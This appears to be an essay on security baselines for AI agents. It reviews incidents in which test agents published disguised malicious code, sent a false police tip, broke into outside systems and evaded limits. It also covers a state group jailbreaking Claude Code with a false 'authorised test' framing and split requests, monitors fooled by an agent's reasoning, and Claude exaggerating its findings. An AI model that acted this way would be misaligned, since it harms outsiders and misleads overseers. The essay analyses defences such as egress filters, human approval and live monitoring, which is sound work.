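| Sent traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and messaged people through a file-transfer service (AISI) | Yes |
| Proposed malicious code on GitHub (AISI) | Yes, if AISI had stored the tools in advance; no, if agents had to fetch them from GitHub |
| Used link shorteners to evade limits (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the shorteners were on the list |
| Ran commands on a server through a flaw, or reached restricted data (Anthropic) | No, if the task required that website |
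| Sent the false murder tip (Anthropic) | Only by ruling out the task, which used random websites |

The list works best where someone can predict what the agent will need, as AISI probably could have. It works badly for an agent whose job is to find things out. A research assistant confined to 40 websites can't follow a reference to any other site. A sales agent has to write to people the company has never dealt with, and a coding agent that contributes to public projects has to publish on GitHub, where the AISI attack took place.

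A middle course is to let an agent read most websites but write only to approved ones. Web browsers normally fetch pages with GET requests and submit forms with POST requests, so a filter between the agent and the internet could allow GET requests to most sites and block POST requests to all but a few. This would probably have prevented the police tip and the GitHub accounts while still letting both agents read and download.

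The filter would be imperfect. An agent can send out confidential data in a GET request by putting it in the address of the page it requests. A few websites change records in response to GET, and some use POST for harmless searches, which the filter would block. The filter also has to decrypt the agent's traffic to identify the type of each request. Even so, read-only access by default would suit many research agents, and a deployer could set it up without predicting every site they might visit.

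### Who approves, and what they see

When an agent has to write to the outside world, its deployer can require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. The time this takes depends on how many actions qualify. Suppose a customer service agent sends 300 emails a day and a careful reader needs a minute for each. Checking them all would take five hours, most of the work the agent was supposed to save. If only refunds above €200 and first messages to new contacts needed approval, and there were 15 of those a day, checking would take 15 minutes.

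Requiring approval also causes delays. An agent that asks for approval at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning, and a deployer who bought it to work overnight will be tempted to widen its permissions. Requiring approval for fewer actions reduces these delays. It should also make managers more likely to read each request, since they might see 15 a day instead of 300. But a deployer that sets the threshold for approval too high will miss harm made up of small steps. Opening an account or posting a comment on GitHub looks trivial, and the AISI attack consisted largely of such steps.

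Approvers also need to see the action itself instead of the agent's description of it. In the replays, Mythos 5 reasoned about how to disguise its malicious code. For a payment or an email, software outside the model can show the exact recipient, amount and text. Code is harder to check, since a malicious change can look innocent to someone in a hurry. The GitHub maintainer caught the malicious change in this case despite pressure from fake accounts, but a maintainer knows the project well. An office manager approving an agent's code might not understand it.

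Anyone who read the murder tip would surely have refused it. For a test that fills in forms on random websites, though, it would be easier to block every submission and judge the agent on the completed form. The block has to be outside the model because, in another of Anthropic's cases, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

### Logs that nobody reads in time

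AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed on the morning of the 28th only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer. Staff terminated every run within an hour of the alert, which suggests that AISI could have prevented much of the activity by monitoring the test as it ran.

Harmful actions by an AI agent can go unnoticed in logs for months. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems after a configuration mistake connected the tests to the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts,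 of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found nothing else as serious.

Without the logs, Anthropic could not have warned the organisations affected or ruled out other cases. Spending five minutes on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 400 working years, so Anthropic had Claude read them. However, Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. A monitor might do better if it judged each action before reading the agent's explanation.

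Both organisations have moved towards checks that can stop harmful actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is building monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. A baseline should likewise require a live check on anything an agent sends, submits or publishes outside the organisation.

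Logs still have to be kept long enough to be searched months later. The electricity grid's 90-day minimum would barely have covered the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the police, and it would have allowed the company to delete the January transcripts months before anyone looked at them. The card standard's 12-month minimum would have preserved both sets of records.

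## Attackers, open-weight models and dangerous discoveries

Nobody at OpenAI, AISI or Anthropic wanted their agents to harm outsiders, but criminals and hostile governments do. They will not follow a security baseline when they run their own agents. A baseline can still make it harder for them to take over agents run by others.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the company's account of the attack, which begins in June.

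That month, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advert and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer through a recruitment site. After several interviews with a fake company, the engineer downloaded a coding exercise onto a work computer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the exercise contained malware built to evade the computer's security software.

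On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two engineers on the wallet team. One of those computers held a token that allowed its holder to install new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the attackers used the token to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They apparently didn't need the wallets' secret keys, since Binance found no evidence that any had leaked (*Security Incident Update*). In the first four minutes, five wallets sent out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

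Only one of these steps involved AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, reviewed the others in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* and concluded, "None of it required a model." Segal sells software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, but the list of steps supports the claim.

| Step | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|
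| Malware in a coding exercise | Running strangers' code only in a disposable virtual machine; egress control, if it blocked the malware's connection to the attackers |
| Takeover of two more computers with the AI tool's help | Least privilege for the tool; an alert on unusual use of it |
| Use of a stolen token to install a program | A token with narrower permissions that expires within minutes |
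| Transfers out of the wallets | A limit on the total per hour, enforced outside the signing service |

Neither AsiaOne nor Muncaster explains how the AI tool helped the attackers reach the other computers, so it is hard to say which control would have mattered most. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' machines, least privilege would have removed that ability or made it depend on the colleague's approval. If the attackers used the tool to send a malicious file under a trusted name, the recipients' computers needed to treat the file as if it came from a stranger. Under David C's rule of thumb, which covers both possibilities, the tool should have had no more access than the second engineer while that engineer's account was using it. The engineer presumably had no right to control the wallet team's computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

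Egress control would have been easier to apply to the tool and the signing service than to the engineers' laptops. Programmers often download unfamiliar software, and Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that their laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work. EconoTimes' *Zhao Urges Outbound Monitoring as AI Speeds Vulnerability Searches* reports that Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, now urges companies to monitor their outbound traffic. Monitoring offers less protection than blocking, but it may be the most a company can manage on a programmer's laptop.

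The limit on transfers is the same control that protects the furniture manufacturer from paying a €184,000 invoice. An exchange has to pay strangers, so it can't restrict payments to a short list of approved payees, but it can cap how much it sends in an hour without a second person's approval. Binance received an alert about large transfers, but the last theft came nearly four hours after the first because suspending withdrawals did not cancel every authorisation the attackers had obtained. Staff had to invent a procedure for revoking the rest. A rule that access must be revocable should therefore require companies to practise revoking it.

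EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that co-chief executive Yi He said the company had also loosened some employee permissions during the year's drive to adopt AI. Yi He did not link those permissions to the theft. But a company rushing to adopt AI is likely to widen access before thinking it through, and a scheduled access review forces someone to reconsider it. Tagliabue's (2026) *El fundador de Binance reconoció que la “complacencia” de los líderes* reports that Zhao, who is still the largest shareholder, blamed complacency among the company's leaders.

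A capability trigger would have done little here, since a modest model would probably have served the attackers as well as an advanced one.

An engineer who suspects that a coding exercise was malicious can't report it without admitting to job-hunting on a work computer. Segal considers this the most neglected weakness, and no access control addresses it. Segal doesn't know whether it delayed anyone at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. This promise would cost nothing, and a baseline could easily include it.

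### Attackers who run the agent themselves

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a hacking group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

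Human operators chose the targets and built software that ran many copies of Claude, each with a narrow task. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen credentials and sorted the data it found. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. To get around Claude's training, the operators told it that it was doing authorised tests for a security firm, and split the attack into requests that each looked harmless.

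Rules for deployers are useless against such a group. It wanted its agents to have as much access as possible, and it would not have filed an inventory. Protection had to come from Anthropic, which could see what its customers were doing, and from the targets' own security.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts, and told the affected organisations and the authorities. Because the individual requests looked innocent, monitoring has to cover patterns across an account, such as thousands of requests sent at a rate of several per second. Anthropic detected the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Few companies sell access to the most powerful models, and the threshold laws already cover most of them, so a capability trigger is a sensible way to decide who must monitor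 for misuse.

Dan Goodin's Ars Technica article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside experts doubted parts of the account. They pointed out that Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other companies check the story or search their own networks. They also noted that the success rate was low and that attackers had automated parts of their work for years. Anthropic also had to correct its first description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several a second.

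The 80 to 90% figure is especially uncertain because Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the share. Nine-tenths of the requests might be routine scanning that an ordinary script could do, with people making the difficult decisions. Anthropic also acknowledged in its report that Claude exaggerated its findings, claiming credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. These doubts matter less now because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them, which shows that models can do this kind of work, whatever share Claude did in 2025.

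The group mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Patching, multi-factor login and divided networks work against those tools whether a person or a model is using them. But an agent's speed leaves less time to respond. Capita took 58 hours to isolate one computer, and an agent could do a great deal in that time. Speed can also reveal an agent, because no person tries to log in to several servers a second, and software can automatically lock an account that does.

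### Models that no provider monitors

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. If the espionage group had used one on its own servers, no AI company could have seen its requests or banned its account. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

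Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap in hacking ability, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

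Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If Epoch's gap holds, an open model with similar hacking ability should exist by about February 2027. An attacker would still need to pay for the chips to run it, and running a thousand copies at once is expensive, which would hold back a teenager more than a government. The gap could widen if developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, or shrink if they get better at copying what closed models can do.

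This problem doesn't arise with honest deployers. If the furniture manufacturer switched its invoice agent to an open model, the payment limit and the firewall would work as before. A baseline suits open models well in that respect, because it doesn't rely on the developer to watch how customers use the models.

The last opportunity to act against dishonest users of an open-weight model is before its release, when only a rule aimed at developers applies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. The company trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. This version was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss models.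 This is a much better test than checking whether the finished model refuses a dangerous question.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by filtering out text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. But the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering may also work less well for hacking, because much of the knowledge it requires is also needed for ordinary programming.

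The law can do little once an open-weight model has been released. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to order a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer could take down its download page, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers, and attackers would ignore the order. A capability threshold also relies on the tests available at release. If someone finds a way three months later to make the model much better at hacking, the developer can't add a safeguard to the copies already downloaded.

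Stolen weights cause the same trouble as published ones, and here a trigger and a baseline can work together. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give serious help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under the company's own framework this called for stricter security, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because weights are enormous and a model's answers are small. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, and a limit of one megabyte a second:

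time to copy the weights = 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That gives the security team more than a week to notice the theft. The measure is a form of egress control, and who needed it depended on a capability test.

### Discoveries that are dangerous to publish

Suppose a developer runs its model on a machine with no outside connection, gives it only the permissions its task requires and logs every action. A researcher asks the model to look for weaknesses in a widely used encryption method, and it finds one. Every control has worked, but the researcher now has a few pages of mathematics that could do worldwide damage.

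Anthropic and OpenAI have faced a version of this problem. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. According to The Record, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

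Egress control checks where information goes, and here it went to people entitled to read it. The companies had to decide who else could see the findings and when, as a government does with secret documents. They report they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Secrecy will probably delay others by months rather than years. Two companies made their discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could too. The announcement also gives others a reason to look, though the companies could hardly have persuaded anyone to switch without it. If open models stay three months behind closed ones in mathematics as well, the ability to find such weaknesses may soon spread far beyond a few American companies.

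Withholding a discovery isn't always right, either. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers of an internal model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One contained a new attack, which a panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) did not break the American standards, though they expected it to improve. Because the work was published, outside experts could check it and the public could learn how serious the threat was. Shafi Goldwasser, a prominent cryptographer, has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

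Anthropic published one set of findings and withheld the other. Both decisions look reasonable, but the company made them largely on its own judgement. SB 53's categories of incident would probably not cover a dangerous discovery that had harmed nobody, and a baseline based on access would not address such discoveries. A better rule could require developers whose models can produce such results to name the officials they will tell, limit who inside the company can read the findings, and agree a date for reviewing whether the findings should stay secret. The rule would need a capability trigger so that it applied only to those developers.

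Biology presents a similar problem. A model that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. In both cases the agent only sends ordinary text to a customer, which requires no stolen credentials or forbidden connection. Providers can block the most dangerous requests and give vetted scientists wider access, as some already do, but this again requires a provider to control the model.

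### How far better defences go

Supporters of baselines have a good reply to much of this. If hospitals, banks and small manufacturers were all harder to break into, attackers would do less damage no matter which model they used or where they got it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of the argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They expect it to become harder to control who can build or use a capability as more developers acquire it, and conclude that societies also need to reduce the harm it causes once it has spread. A baseline can reduce that harm without anyone having to identify the attacker.

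It has clear limits, though. Suppose an attacker tries 30 organisations and has a 10% chance of getting into each. If a baseline cuts that chance to 4%, and the attempts are independent:

expected break-ins: 30 × 0.10 = 3 before, 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 after

chance of at least one: 1 − 0.90³⁰ ≈ 96% before, 1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71% after

The total damage falls by 60%, which would be an excellent result for a security rule, but an attacker who needs only one victim is still likely to find one. AI also makes extra attempts easier. If the attacker tried 75 organisations instead of 30, the expected number of break-ins would be back to three. The baseline would then have kept break-ins from rising, which is valuable, but people could easily mistake the unchanged number for failure.

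Open models take six or seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so defenders have a chance to use the better models first to find and fix their own flaws. Cyber Essentials' 14-day deadline for patches fits easily into that period. But the electricity grid's rule on network monitoring took more than three years just to get approved, and replacing hospital equipment that can't support modern logins also takes longer than the gap allows. The gap protects only organisations that can act quickly, which excludes many small ones.

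Some weaknesses also affect everyone who follows the rules. A hospital could comply with HHS's proposed encryption requirement and still use a method that turns out to be broken. A baseline should therefore require organisations to encrypt their data, know which encryption method they use and be able to replace it. Even a quick replacement would not protect records that a thief had already copied in the hope of decrypting them later.

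Defences against biological harm are slower still. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine but far too slow to prevent the pandemic. A law could set a useful baseline in this field too, by requiring all companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers are asking for, as many already do. But an attacker would need only one supplier that didn't check, perhaps in a country without such a law. For harms this large, it is worth trying to keep the most dangerous help out of a model before anyone can download it, even if some developers abroad will not.
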